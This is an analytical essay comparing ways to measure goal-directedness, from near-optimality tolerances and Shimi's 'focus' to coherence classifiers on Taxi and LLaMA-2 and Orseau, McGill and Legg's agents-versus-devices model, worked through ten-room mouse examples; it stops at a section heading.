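Xu and Rivera use three of these definitions in one paper. They first propose sampling a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum. In their step-by-step summary they specify an ε-greedy policy, and in their larger experiments they use policies trained on the chosen reward functions. These definitions can pick out different policies. With ε = 0.4 in the ten rooms, the only deterministic mouse that meets the first definition is the one that finds all ten pieces, while an ε-greedy mouse with the same ε misses two pieces on average.

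| Definition of nearly optimal | Unaffected by rescaling? | Unaffected by an added constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Within a fixed amount of the optimum | No, unless the amount is rescaled too | Yes |
| At least a fixed percentage of the optimum | Yes | No |
| Small normalised regret | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action in all but a fraction of states | Yes | Yes |
| Epsilon-greedy | Yes | Yes |
| Soft-optimal | No, unless β changes to compensate | Yes |
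| Product of training stopped early | Depends on the algorithm | Depends on the algorithm |

### Passing through indifference

The two-state example shows what kind of policy a fixed tolerance can count as nearly optimal. Let a and b be the rewards for ending a step in A and in B, each independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let γ be close to 1, so that only the average reward per step matters. Settling in the better state earns the larger of a and b per step. Shuttling between the states earns (a + b)/2 per step, which is |a − b|/2 less.

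This loss is at most 0.1 when a and b differ by no more than 0.2. The possible pairs (a, b) form a square with sides of length 2 and area 4. The pairs where a and b differ by more than 0.2 fill two triangles in opposite corners, with a combined area of 1.8² = 3.24. The remaining area is 0.76, or 19% of the square. The circular policy, which scored 0 on the strict test with state rewards, is therefore within 0.1 per step of optimal for 19% of all reward functions.

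All of these reward functions give A and B nearly equal rewards. For about half of them, a and b differ by no more than 0.1, so even a system that settles in the worse state passes. Passing shows only that the choice of state made little difference to the reward. The share of such reward functions also depends on the scale, rising from 19% to 36% if the rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the tolerance stays at 0.1.

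The percentage version gives even stranger results here. For 5% of the reward functions, the optimum is positive and shuttling earns at least 90% of it. Adding 1 to both rewards raises that share to 20%, although it doesn't change which state is better or by how much. Before the change, both rewards are negative in a quarter of cases, and then even the optimal policy falls short of 90% of its own reward.

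Normalising closes the gap. The best policy earns the larger of the two rewards per step and the worst earns the smaller, so the normalised regret of shuttling is

(|a − b| / 2) / |a − b| = 1/2

whatever a and b are, as long as they differ. A test with a tolerance below 0.5 rejects shuttling for every such reward function. Staying put also has a normalised regret of 1/2 when the tester averages over the two starting states.

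Normalised regret gives a small reward little weight when a larger one is available, which the strict test could not do. Suppose each of the ten rooms holds a crumb that is a thousandth of a cheese, and an eleventh room holds a whole cheese. A mouse that finds the whole cheese but misses every crumb has a normalised regret of about 0.01. Without the eleventh room, missing every crumb gives a normalised regret of 1. This is the correct result, rather than a return of the strict test's fragility, if nothing but the crumbs contributes to utility, since calling them thousandths is then only a choice of unit.

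### Trying without succeeding

Normalised regret still measures success, and a system can try hard and fail. In *Focus*, the AI alignment researcher Adam Shimi (adamShimi, 2020) argues that success is the wrong measure. He accepts Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour, but he objects when people also predict that the system will achieve the goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it still tries to win. Similarly, a weak human player may be trying just as hard as a champion.

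Two policies can have the same regret even when assuming a goal helps to predict only one of them. Suppose that AlphaGo loses every game against AlphaZero and that a perfect player would win every game. AlphaGo then has a normalised regret of 1, the same as a player who resigns on the first move. But their moves are very different, and assuming that the player wants to win helps to predict AlphaGo's moves, as in Dennett's chess example, but not the resigning player's.

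Shimi does not discard competence altogether. He allows that some minimum may be necessary, because if a player is bad enough it becomes debatable whether the player is trying to win at all. His proposal is to measure what he calls focus, meaning how much a system is trying to achieve a particular goal. It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error so that it earns more reward. The calculation has four steps:

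1. Describe the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce for this reward, including the intermediate policies from unfinished training.
3. Choose a distance between policies. For deterministic policies this can be the Hamming distance, the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. For policies that involve chance, it can build on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.
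4. Make the system's focus inversely proportional to its distance from the collected set.

A half-trained Go program belongs to the set, so it has maximal focus on winning even if it loses most of its games. Focus compares a policy with policies that aim at the goal, however well they achieve it.

The difficulty is deciding how much training to require. If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, every policy belongs to the set, because it could have been the starting policy. adamShimi calls this the return of the "ghost of competence" and suggests requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the estimated value of every state or action once.

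This minimum is too strict in the ten rooms. Suppose the goal states are those in which the mouse has just found cheese, and the learner records the reward behind each door it tries and then picks the better door. With no minimum, the set contains all 1,024 policies. Once the learner has tried every door, only the perfect policy is left. The eight-cheese mouse is then at a distance of 2, so focus just counts wrong choices.

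Joe Collman raised the same problem for Go. Requiring a program to have visited every position is too strict, because such a program would be extremely capable. If a program estimates the value of positions it has never visited, requiring only that every estimate has changed once is too lenient. Shimi replied that he no longer believed in his condition and had no good replacement.

Rohin Shah agreed that goal-directedness should not require full competence but doubted the construction. He considers generalisation, the ability to act sensibly in new situations, a key feature of goal-directedness, and reinforcement learning was typically terrible at it when he wrote. The basic form of SARSA, the algorithm Shimi gave as an example, does not generalise at all, because it keeps a table of values and updates only the entry for the state and action just tried. If training must cover every state,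 the comparison policies also reflect information that the policy being tested may lack. Shah imagined someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. Policies trained on that fruit would avoid it, so the test would give the person a lower score for a reasonable choice.

Shimi called this example "spot on", though he thought the person could still have high focus if such experiments were rare. He added that focus captures only one aspect of goal-directedness, and that including algorithms that learn a model of their environment might add some generalisation. Shah raised a different problem: if every possible algorithm is included, any policy counts as trained for a given goal, because someone could write an algorithm that outputs that policy when given that goal and learns normally otherwise. Shimi agreed that excluding such cases was the main problem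 and wondered whether reinforcement learning was the wrong tool, but he still expected that focus could be measured somehow.

The choice of goal is also a problem, because if the goal includes every state, all policies are optimal and every system has maximal focus on it. Shimi would therefore give less weight to goals that are easy to satisfy. Collman objected that a system that only fetches bananas should not count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". He proposed defining a goal across many environments and using the system's lowest focus in any of them. One environment could have no bananas and a chess position with a checkmate available in one move.

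Shimi liked the idea but still wanted to weight goals by their size, because he held that a larger goal always gets at least as much focus as a smaller one it contains. Collman's example appears to be an exception. In an environment with no bananas, training a system to get bananas never earns a reward and could leave any policy in place, including one that ignores the checkmate. Training it to get either bananas or checkmate would teach it to play the checkmate. A banana-fetcher that ignores the chessboard can therefore have maximal focus there on getting bananas, but less on the larger goal of getting either one.

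Michele Campolo's objection concerns the Hamming distance, the fraction of states on which two policies differ. He described a row of N states in which a system can move one state forward or return to the start. One system learns to reach state k and another learns to reach state k + 1. Their policies differ only at state k, where the first turns back and the second goes on, so the distance between them approaches zero as N grows. The first system never reaches state k + 1, and an observer can see this from where it turns back, although Shimi suggested that behaviour may be unable to distinguish the two goals. The first system's normalised regret for the second goal is 1 when it begins at the start of the row. Like the count of wrong states on the cliff path, the Hamming distance ignores what a difference in behaviour leads to.

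Alex Flint doubted that any measure of distance between policies could reflect how similarly they behave, because changing the sign of one number in a neural network can make purposeful behaviour chaotic. Shimi answered that his policies describe what a system does in each state, not how it works internally, so the distance does compare behaviour. He granted that comparing internal structure would be much harder.

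Another commenter, xuan, described joint research that replaces training with an explicit model of limited planning. In that model, an agent searches for a route to its goal with a fixed computational budget. If the budget runs out before it finds one, the agent heads for the most promising intermediate state so far. Search quality and budget size are separate parameters, which xuan compares to competence and effort. A skilled player who thinks for a second and a poor player who thinks for an hour may both lose, but the model can represent both as trying to win, attributing the first player's mistakes to a small budget and the second's to poor search.

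## Counting reward functions with near-optimal policies

The strict score based on uniform reward sampling (URS) gives a policy no credit for being nearly optimal. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto propose to change this. They still divide one sampling probability by another, but they change how the tester draws the goal-directed policies:

1. Draw a number k that sets how sparse the rewards are.
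2. Draw a reward function with that sparsity, on states or on transitions.
3. Draw a performance level m between 0 and 100, with high values more likely than low ones.
4. Draw a policy whose expected reward is m% of the optimum, for example by training a policy and stopping early.

The tester then trains a classifier to distinguish these policies from random ones, as before. If m is always 100, the procedure reduces to the original measure. Xu, Ngo and Soto do not say how strongly to favour high values of m, and they call their model "somewhat hacky" because it assumes that single numbers can capture simplicity and suboptimality.

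Step 4 is hard to follow literally. In the ten-room example, with cheese as the reward, 45 policies reach exactly 80% of the optimum, but none reaches exactly 85%, because a deterministic policy always collects a whole number of pieces. With random rewards, hardly any value of m matches a policy exactly. The tester therefore has to accept every policy that reaches at least m%, or take the one that comes closest. Percentages also fail when the optimum is negative, so it is safer to define m by normalised regret.

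In a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Xu and Rivera give a five-step version. The tester draws a sparsity level, picks which states or transitions carry rewards, draws the rewards, draws a number ε between 0 and 1, and then draws a policy. Depending on which of the paper's two definitions the tester uses, the policy is either within ε of the optimum or ε-greedy.

The choice affects the score as well as the set of policies. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) can draw deterministic policies within ε of the optimum, but it never draws an ε-greedy policy, so the score for an ε-greedy policy would have a zero in its denominator. A classifier could also separate the two groups by checking for randomness. One fix is to randomise only once, when constructing the policy. For each state, the tester keeps the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. The resulting policy is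 deterministic.

### What a uniform draw returns

Suppose the tester accepts every policy that reaches at least 80% of the optimum and picks one of them uniformly at random. In the ten rooms, one policy finds all the cheese, 10 miss one piece and 45 miss two, the most the rule allows. The tester therefore has about an 80% chance (45 in 56) of picking a policy that misses two pieces.

In a walk through 100 rooms, about 7 × 10²⁰ policies find at least 80 pieces, and about 76% of them find exactly 80. The perfect policy is in the set, but the tester will practically never draw it. A policy drawn uniformly from those that reach at least m% will therefore usually barely reach it.

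This is a good reason to favour high values of m. If m is 50, the set contains 638 of the 1,024 ten-room policies, so drawing from it is much like drawing at random. The more often m is low, the more the supposedly goal-directed policies resemble the random ones. But if m is nearly always close to 100, the measure again rejects policies for small mistakes.

The two-state example shows the same trade-off. Suppose the rewards are on states, γ is close to 1, and the tester requires normalised regret, averaged over both starting states, to be at most 1 − m/100. Shuttling and staying put each have a normalised regret of 1/2, so when m is 50 or less, both are acceptable, as is settling in the better state. If m is uniform between 0 and 100, each settling policy scores 4/3, while shuttling and staying put each score 2/3. If the probability of m is proportional to m, the scores are 5/3 and 1/3. The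 strict scores were 2 and 0, so the tolerance raises the score for circular behaviour and lowers it for settling.

### Training habits and performance weights

Uniform draws are feasible only when the tester can list the policies. An environment with 500 states and six actions has 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a 390-digit number and far too many to list. Training a policy and stopping early avoids listing them, but Xu, Ngo and Soto point out that a method for finding near-optimal policies may have inductive biases, meaning it tends to find some solutions and not others, which would make the draws non-uniform.

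Suppose a learner starts with the wrong door in every room and corrects one room per walk, beginning with the first. If the tester stops it at eight cheeses, it always misses rooms 9 and 10, so it produces only one of the 45 eight-cheese policies. A learner that works backwards always misses rooms 1 and 2. A classifier trained on the first learner's policies could succeed by checking the last two rooms. It might then rate a mouse low for picking the wrong door in rooms 3 and 6, although that mouse finds as much cheese.

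Xu, Ngo and Soto also suggest sampling from all policies, weighted by their performance on the reward function. This removes the cut-off and the need to know the optimum, which may be impossible to find in a complicated environment. They do not give a formula, and the obvious choice, weighting each policy by its total reward, works badly. If each mouse is weighted by the number of cheeses it finds, the sampled mice find 5.5 pieces on average, barely more than the 5 of a random mouse, because there are so many mediocre policies. The formula also fails when total reward is negative, because sampling weights cannot be negative.

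Exponential weights do better. Suppose each piece of cheese multiplies a policy's weight by four. The drawn mouse then takes the cheese door in each room with probability 4/5, independently of the other rooms. This is the same distribution as drawing one-time slips with ε = 0.4. The table gives the resulting scores with cheese as the only reward function, to make the effects of the sampling rules easy to compare.

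| Cheeses found | At least 80%, uniform draw | At least m%, m uniform | At least m%, m favouring high values | One-time slips, or exponential weights | Weight equal to cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3 | 115 | 214 | 110 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 18.3 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 27.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In the fourth column, the probability of m is again proportional to m. Under the strict test, the perfect mouse would score 1,024 and every other mouse 0. Every rule except the fixed 80% rule gives the perfect mouse a higher score than the eight-cheese mouse, but how much higher varies widely.

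These scores depend on the tester already knowing that cheese is the goal. If the tester instead draws random rewards for the doors, every deterministic policy still scores 1 under each of these rules that gives valid probabilities, just as it did under the strict test. Even with a tolerance for mistakes, the tester still has to decide which goals are plausible.

A commenter on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* proposed a measure that doesn't use reward functions. The tester writes the policy's transition probabilities as a matrix and adds up the absolute values of the real parts of its eigenvalues, which reflect how quickly the system reaches a steady state. A lower sum means a more coherent policy. In the two-state example, the sum is 1 for settling in either state and 2 for shuttling or staying put, which agrees with the state-reward scores. But the sum is also 1 for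 a system that flips a coin at every step, so the measure cannot distinguish settling from moving at random.

### A taxi with random goals

None of the experiments sampled a value of m or ε. The random MDP experiment used exactly optimal policies. For larger environments, Xu and Rivera trained policies on the sampled reward functions and treated these policies as near-optimal.

Their main test environment was Taxi, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a taxi on a small grid must pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions: four movements, picking up and dropping off. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

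Xu and Rivera trained 50 such tables on dense rewards (URS), which covered every state, and 50 on sparse rewards drawn by uniform sparsity sampling (USS), which covered 1% of states and left the rest near zero. They then used a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between states, to classify which kind of reward had produced each policy. They gave the network only the policies and not the tables, because sparse rewards left smaller numbers in the tables, and a classifier could have used this difference without detecting anything about goals.

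They compared sparse with dense rewards partly because trained policies can be too easy to distinguish from random ones. The classifier's probabilities then cluster near 0 or 1, where small errors produce huge changes in the score. The two comparisons can be combined by multiplication:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

With enough training, the classifiers reached a loss below 0.2 on policies held out for testing. If this is the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier that always outputs 50% would have a loss of about 0.69, so the best classifiers did well. But the researchers added any classifier with a test loss below 0.6 to the ensemble for later experiments. The test set was small, since there were only 100 policies in total, and selecting classifiers by their test loss makes that loss a less independent check of their performance.

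A low loss also shows only that the two kinds of training produce policies that differ in some way. How the classifiers rate policies from other sources indicates whether those differences have to do with goals. An earlier version of the experiment, from April 2024, had encouraging results on this question, but the paper did not reproduce them.

| | Earlier version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| States with sparse rewards | Only states that end an episode | 1% of all states |
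| Training per sampled policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Policies trained on Taxi's normal reward | Rated as sparse, with ratings falling after about 10,000 episodes | Rated as dense after more than about ten episodes, with no later change |
| Policies with 70 to 80 damaged actions | Rated lower | Rated about the same |

The damaged policies are the most informative case. The researchers changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's 500 choices so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer optimal for any goal of the kind Wentworth considers, which values only final outcomes. These changes barely affected the ratings.

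Xu and Rivera then swapped the actions in pairs throughout the policy. In Taxi's standard numbering, this reverses every movement, so a taxi that drove towards its passenger now drives away. The ratings still did not change. They concluded that their classifiers were detecting something other than Wentworth's kind of coherence, such as how often a policy stays where it is, which the swap preserves.

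Xu and Rivera's classifiers also rated policies trained on Taxi's normal reward as products of dense rewards. This is puzzling because the reward is sparse by the definition in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), which requires that only a small share of transitions earn more than the usual base reward. Taxi gives 20 points for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step, so only a delivery earns more than the base reward of −1. Xu and Rivera suggest that the classifiers did this because the taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, while policies trained on random state rewards can return to a rewarding state repeatedly.

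In the earlier version, ratings fell once policies had trained for much longer than the classifier's examples, which raised the worry that testing a system might take about as much computation as training it. The ratings in the paper stay flat as training continues, which removes that worry, and Xu and Rivera count this as a success. But the ratings also stay the same when the policy gets stuck in loops and when the taxi drives backwards, so they may not depend on competence or goals at all.

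Xu and Rivera also tested policies produced by Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses actions by simulating their consequences. The classifiers rated these about the same as ordinary trained policies, but with less confidence. When the researchers randomly replaced half of the policies' stay-in-place actions with movements, they were surprised that the classifiers rated the policies even more strongly as products of dense rewards. Raising the share of rewarded states from 1% to 10% moved all the ratings much closer to sparse. Xu and Rivera describe these generalisation tests as inconclusive.

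They also asked whether Wentworth's definition was the right standard. For each entry Q(s, a) in a Taxi table, they computed its distance from the best discounted value at the next state:

|Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)|

This distance should approach zero if immediate rewards have little weight, but it grew during training. In a fully trained table, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ max Q(s′, a′), so the distance equals the size of the immediate reward, which is at least 1 for every step in Taxi. If the table starts with zeros everywhere, the distance starts at zero and has to rise. The test shows that Taxi gives a nonzero reward at every step, which Wentworth's condition excludes, but it shows little about whether the taxi has a long-term goal.

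Part of the difficulty may come from using training length to control optimality. Sparse rewards usually take longer to learn from, so after the same number of episodes the sparse policies may be further from optimal than the dense ones. A classifier could then detect unfinished learning instead of sparse goals. Matching the two groups by normalised regret would remove this difference, but not the other effects of Q-learning on the policies.

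### Sparse loss in a language model

In the same paper, Xu and Rivera tried to extend the measure to LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. The experiment is still instructive because it replaced sparse rewards with a sparse training loss.

They fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One version learned from its prediction errors on every token, which they called dense loss. Two sparse versions learned from only one or ten random tokens per text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish dense from sparse training using the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

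To check that the classifier had not just memorised features of GSM8K, they tested it on models fine-tuned on Orca-Math, another set of mathematics problems. It rated the one-token models the most sparse, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense models. A classifier trained to separate ten-token from dense models also rated the one-token models the most sparse, although it had not been trained on any. Accuracy exceeded 70% for the dense loss.

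The ordering is evidence that the sparsity of the loss has a detectable effect that carries over between two similar datasets, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. Removing the reward from most states of an MDP changes which policies are optimal, whereas keeping the loss on only one randomly chosen token does not change which predictions are best. This is because, for any given text, the expected loss on a random token equals the average loss over all tokens. The sparse loss does give the model less information at each step, so the classifier may be detecting noisier or less complete training.

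In one place, the paper also describes the sparse loss as covering the *last* tokens. That would be a different objective, because the final answer comes at the end. Even then, the model would learn to predict the ending of a correct solution it has been shown. It would not have to choose a series of steps that leads to a distant reward, which is what makes sparse rewards relevant to planning. The published code may also have a problem, because it selects random positions separately for the model's predictions and for the correct tokens. Unless both selections pick the same positions, the sparse models learned from mismatched pairs.

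Xu and Rivera report one test on a model trained by a different method, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They regard this method as sparse because it updates the model once per text. Their one-token classifier identified the model as sparse with about 66% accuracy, a result they call tentative. The earlier Taxi work included a guess that models trained this way would not look very coherent. There was no independent way to tell which models have goals, so either result could have counted as a success.

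Later research supports the suspicion that a classifier can detect training without detecting goals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences on the first five tokens of unrelated web text were enough to reveal the subject. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced differences associated with words such as "culinary".

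The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to the differences identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. These traces reflect the subject of the training rather than the sparsity of the loss, so they do not directly explain the LLaMA result. However, they show how easily fine-tuning leaves marks unrelated to pursuing a goal.

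### Criticism and other approaches since 2024

Later research has mostly criticised the classifiers or taken a different approach, and there appears to be no published test of the m% procedure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise two objections to looking for goals inside a model. Different systems may implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so a classifier that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can be seeking cheese without representing cheese.

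These objections apply to the LLaMA classifier, which took internal activations as input, but not in the same way to the Taxi classifiers, which used only what a policy does in each state. Consistent with the first objection, Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had not shown their classifier to work across different types of models.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple classification tasks, then used another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because reordering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing what it computes, so information can be present in raw weights and still be hard to read. Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations,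 from which they recovered a language model agent's approximate beliefs about its own position and the goal's location, and sequences of actions it was planning.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow, instead of with the optimum. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) compares a policy with an improved version of itself. The improved version favours actions that lead to higher returns when the original policy makes the later choices, and incoherence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. Repeating the improvement a limited number of times produces a policy with zero incoherence. Measuring incoherence avoids drawing near-optimal policies at random, but it requires a known reward, whereas Xu, Ngo and Soto wanted to measure goal-directedness without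 knowing the goal.

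## Weighing fit against the simplicity of the goal

Two older measures allowed for mistakes from the start, and neither requires the tester to know the system's goal. Both search through possible goals, scoring each one higher the better it fits the behaviour and lower the more complicated it is. A goal that lists everything the system does fits perfectly, but its description is as long as that of the behaviour itself, so the penalty for complexity cancels out the gain from fit.

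### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's choice between stances into a comparison of two statistical models. The device model describes a system by rules for how it responds to each input. The agent model describes it by a goal and predicts that the system will usually do what best serves that goal. Whichever model gives the observed behaviour a higher probability is the better description.

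Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. The goal of reaching the ground does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive and can play Go well without looking ahead. It still counts as an agent, because a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

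In the agent model, the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues call this an epsilon-greedy policy, but their ε covers only wrong actions, so "slip rate" is a clearer name for it. The mouse that takes the cheese door with probability 0.8 has a slip rate of 0.2.

Suppose a system makes T choices among A actions, only one action is best each time, and k of the choices are wrong. For a utility function u, the probability of this behaviour is

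P(behaviour | u, ε) = (1 − ε)^(T − k) × (ε / (A − 1))^k

An observer rarely knows the slip rate, so the paper averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The average has a simple form:

P(behaviour | u) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × (A − 1)^k]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T choices are wrong. The agent model then takes a weighted average over all the utility functions under consideration, using a prior weight for each. The device model does the same over possible sets of rules. If an observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

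P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent model) / [P(behaviour | agent model) + P(behaviour | device model)]

This error model treats all wrong actions alike, unlike the soft-optimal model that MacDermott and colleagues use.

### Evidence from the ten rooms

The simplest alternative to the explanation that the mouse seeks cheese is that it picks doors at random, which gives every sequence of ten choices a probability of 1/1,024. If cheese is the only goal under consideration and the slip rate is 10%, a particular sequence with two wrong doors has a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1² under the agent model, which is 4.4 times its probability under random choice. The table gives this likelihood ratio for up to three mistakes.

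| Wrong doors | Slip rate of 10% | Unknown slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 357 | 93 |
| 1 | 39.7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

If an observer starts with even odds between cheese-seeking and random choice, the eight-cheese mouse is 81% likely to be seeking cheese if its slip rate is 10%, and 67% likely if the slip rate is unknown. If the mouse had made three mistakes instead of two, the evidence would slightly favour random choice in both cases.

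Leaving the slip rate open weakens the evidence from a perfect record. If every slip rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then every number of mistakes from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand, and a perfect record has a probability of 1/11, or 9%. With the slip rate fixed at 10%, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The open model does worse because it gives much of its weight to mice that slip often, which would almost never finish without a mistake. After three mistakes, leaving the rate open helps, because a slip rate of 30% fits that record better than 10% does.

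The comparison changes on longer walks. A perfect record over T rooms has probability 1/(T + 1) if all slip rates are treated as equally likely, and 0.9^T if the slip rate is fixed at 10%. The first probability is larger from 34 rooms onwards, because a mouse with a 10% slip rate would hardly ever get that far without a mistake.

If we average over slip rates all the way up to 1, a mouse that never finds the cheese also gets a ratio of 93, because a slip rate near 1 fits its choices perfectly. Those choices depend on where the cheese is, but the mouse is avoiding it. In a room with two doors, limiting the slip rate to at most 1/2 solves this problem. The ratio for the mouse that never finds the cheese drops to 1/11, and the ratio for the perfect mouse doubles to 186.

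A model of random choice is also easy to beat. Suppose again that eight of the ten pieces are behind left-hand doors, and that the device model describes a mouse that turns left with some fixed but unknown probability. If a mouse makes j left turns, averaging over that probability in the same way gives its choices a likelihood of 1/(11 × C(10, j)). The following comparison covers four mice, with the slip rate also unknown.

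| Mouse | Cheeses | Left turns | Agent model | Device model | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every piece | 10 | 8 | 1/11 | 1/495 | 98% |
| Misses two pieces on the left | 8 | 6 | 1/495 | 1/2,310 | 82% |
| Misses one piece on each side | 8 | 8 | 1/495 | 1/495 | 50% |
| Always turns left | 8 | 10 | 1/495 | 1/11 | 2% |

Three of these mice find eight cheeses and have the same regret, but their probabilities of being agents range from 2% to 82%. These probabilities depend on which alternative explanations are considered. If random choice were the only alternative, the mouse that always turns left would look as much like a cheese-seeker as the other two.

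### Seven comparisons on a grid

The experiments in *Agents and Devices* use a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The researchers chose the triangle's moves by hand to produce different kinds of behaviour. The agent model had four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon. The device model predicted each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. These inputs give 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules.

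The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under each model. Lower is better, and a difference of d means the path is e^d times as probable under the model with the lower score.

| Behaviour | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
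| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changes its target partway, goal assumed fixed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Same path, goal allowed to change | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The third path is the clearest test of suboptimal behaviour. On a grid, each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo, so the 30 extra steps mean that 15 of the triangle's 66 moves were wrong, a slip rate of 23%, unless it also bumped into walls. The agent model is still favoured by a factor of almost 100,000. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours.

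That factor is about a hundred times larger than for the direct route to the magenta balloon. It measures the strength of the evidence rather than how goal-directed the triangle was, and a longer path provides more evidence. Similarly, if a mouse finds 600 cheeses in 1,000 rooms, the likelihood ratio of cheese-seeking with an unknown slip rate to random choice is about 20 million, while for a perfect mouse in ten rooms it is 93. The first mouse is almost certainly influenced by the cheese, but only weakly. The estimated slip rate, rather than the probability that the mouse is an agent, indicates how strong that influence is.

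For the path with a change of target, the result depends heavily on the error model. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent model allows only one goal for the whole path, many moves count as mistakes, and the evidence favours the device model by a factor of about a trillion. When the researchers let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the evidence favours the agent model by an even larger factor. The penalty for this extra freedom is small when the goal does not change, since it lowers the probability of a path of t steps by a factor of at most t + 1.

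Following walls is a harder case to judge. The paper finds a simple rule for turning at walls a more natural explanation than a desire to avoid them, though it admits that the second is tempting. Its model could not have led to any other conclusion, because all four of the model's goals were balloons. A goal of staying near walls might have competed with the rule. The same is true of running in circles, which can be optimal when moves themselves earn rewards, as in the two-state example.

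Neither model fits the random path. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would yield a score of 138.6, slightly better than either model's score. But the calculation includes only those two models, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. An observer who reads only that percentage will not notice that neither model fits.

### What a goal should cost

Giving four balloons equal weight as possible goals is easy, but a tester who knows nothing about the goal has to consider many more possibilities. If all 1,024 lists of one door per room have equal weight as goals, the agent model gives every sequence of choices the same probability as random choice does, so the test can't distinguish any policy from random choice. The same happens with random rewards on the doors.

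A simplicity prior avoids this by giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Usually, a goal that takes n bits to describe in some programming language has weight 2⁻ⁿ. Xu and Rivera replace simplicity with sparsity, which is easier to compute. Suppose the cheese goal takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8, and all the lists of doors share the remaining 7/8. With the slip rate unknown, the perfect mouse's likelihood ratio falls from 93 to about 12.5. The eight-cheese mouse's ratio falls from 2.1 to about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

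The device model needs a prior too, and Orseau and colleagues first consider the Solomonoff prior, which gives every possible program for the device a weight based on its length. But a general planning program can take a goal and work out the best actions, so adding an agent's goal to that program turns the agent into a device. The device's description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planner. Once the behaviour is complicated enough, that fixed length matters little, so the comparison can never favour the agent model by much.

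The paper's remedy is the speed prior, which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. A device that contains a planner is then penalised heavily if planning is slow. But the agent model's planning time is not penalised, which creates the opposite problem. Any device can be described as an agent whose goal is to do what that device does, so almost everything may begin to look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests doubling the penalty on goals, for example by giving a goal of n bits a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ. A goal that copies a device's rules then incurs twice the penalty, in bits, that the rules themselves do, while the penalty for a goal such as winning at Go stays small.

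The factor of two is only an example, which the paper doesn't derive or test. Its grid experiments used equal weights for the four goals and a simple statistical model for devices, so they provide no evidence about the universal versions of the measure. The answer also depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. The paper treats this as part of Dennett's idea, since whether the intentional stance is useful depends on what other descriptions the observer can use.

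### Complexity that serves a goal

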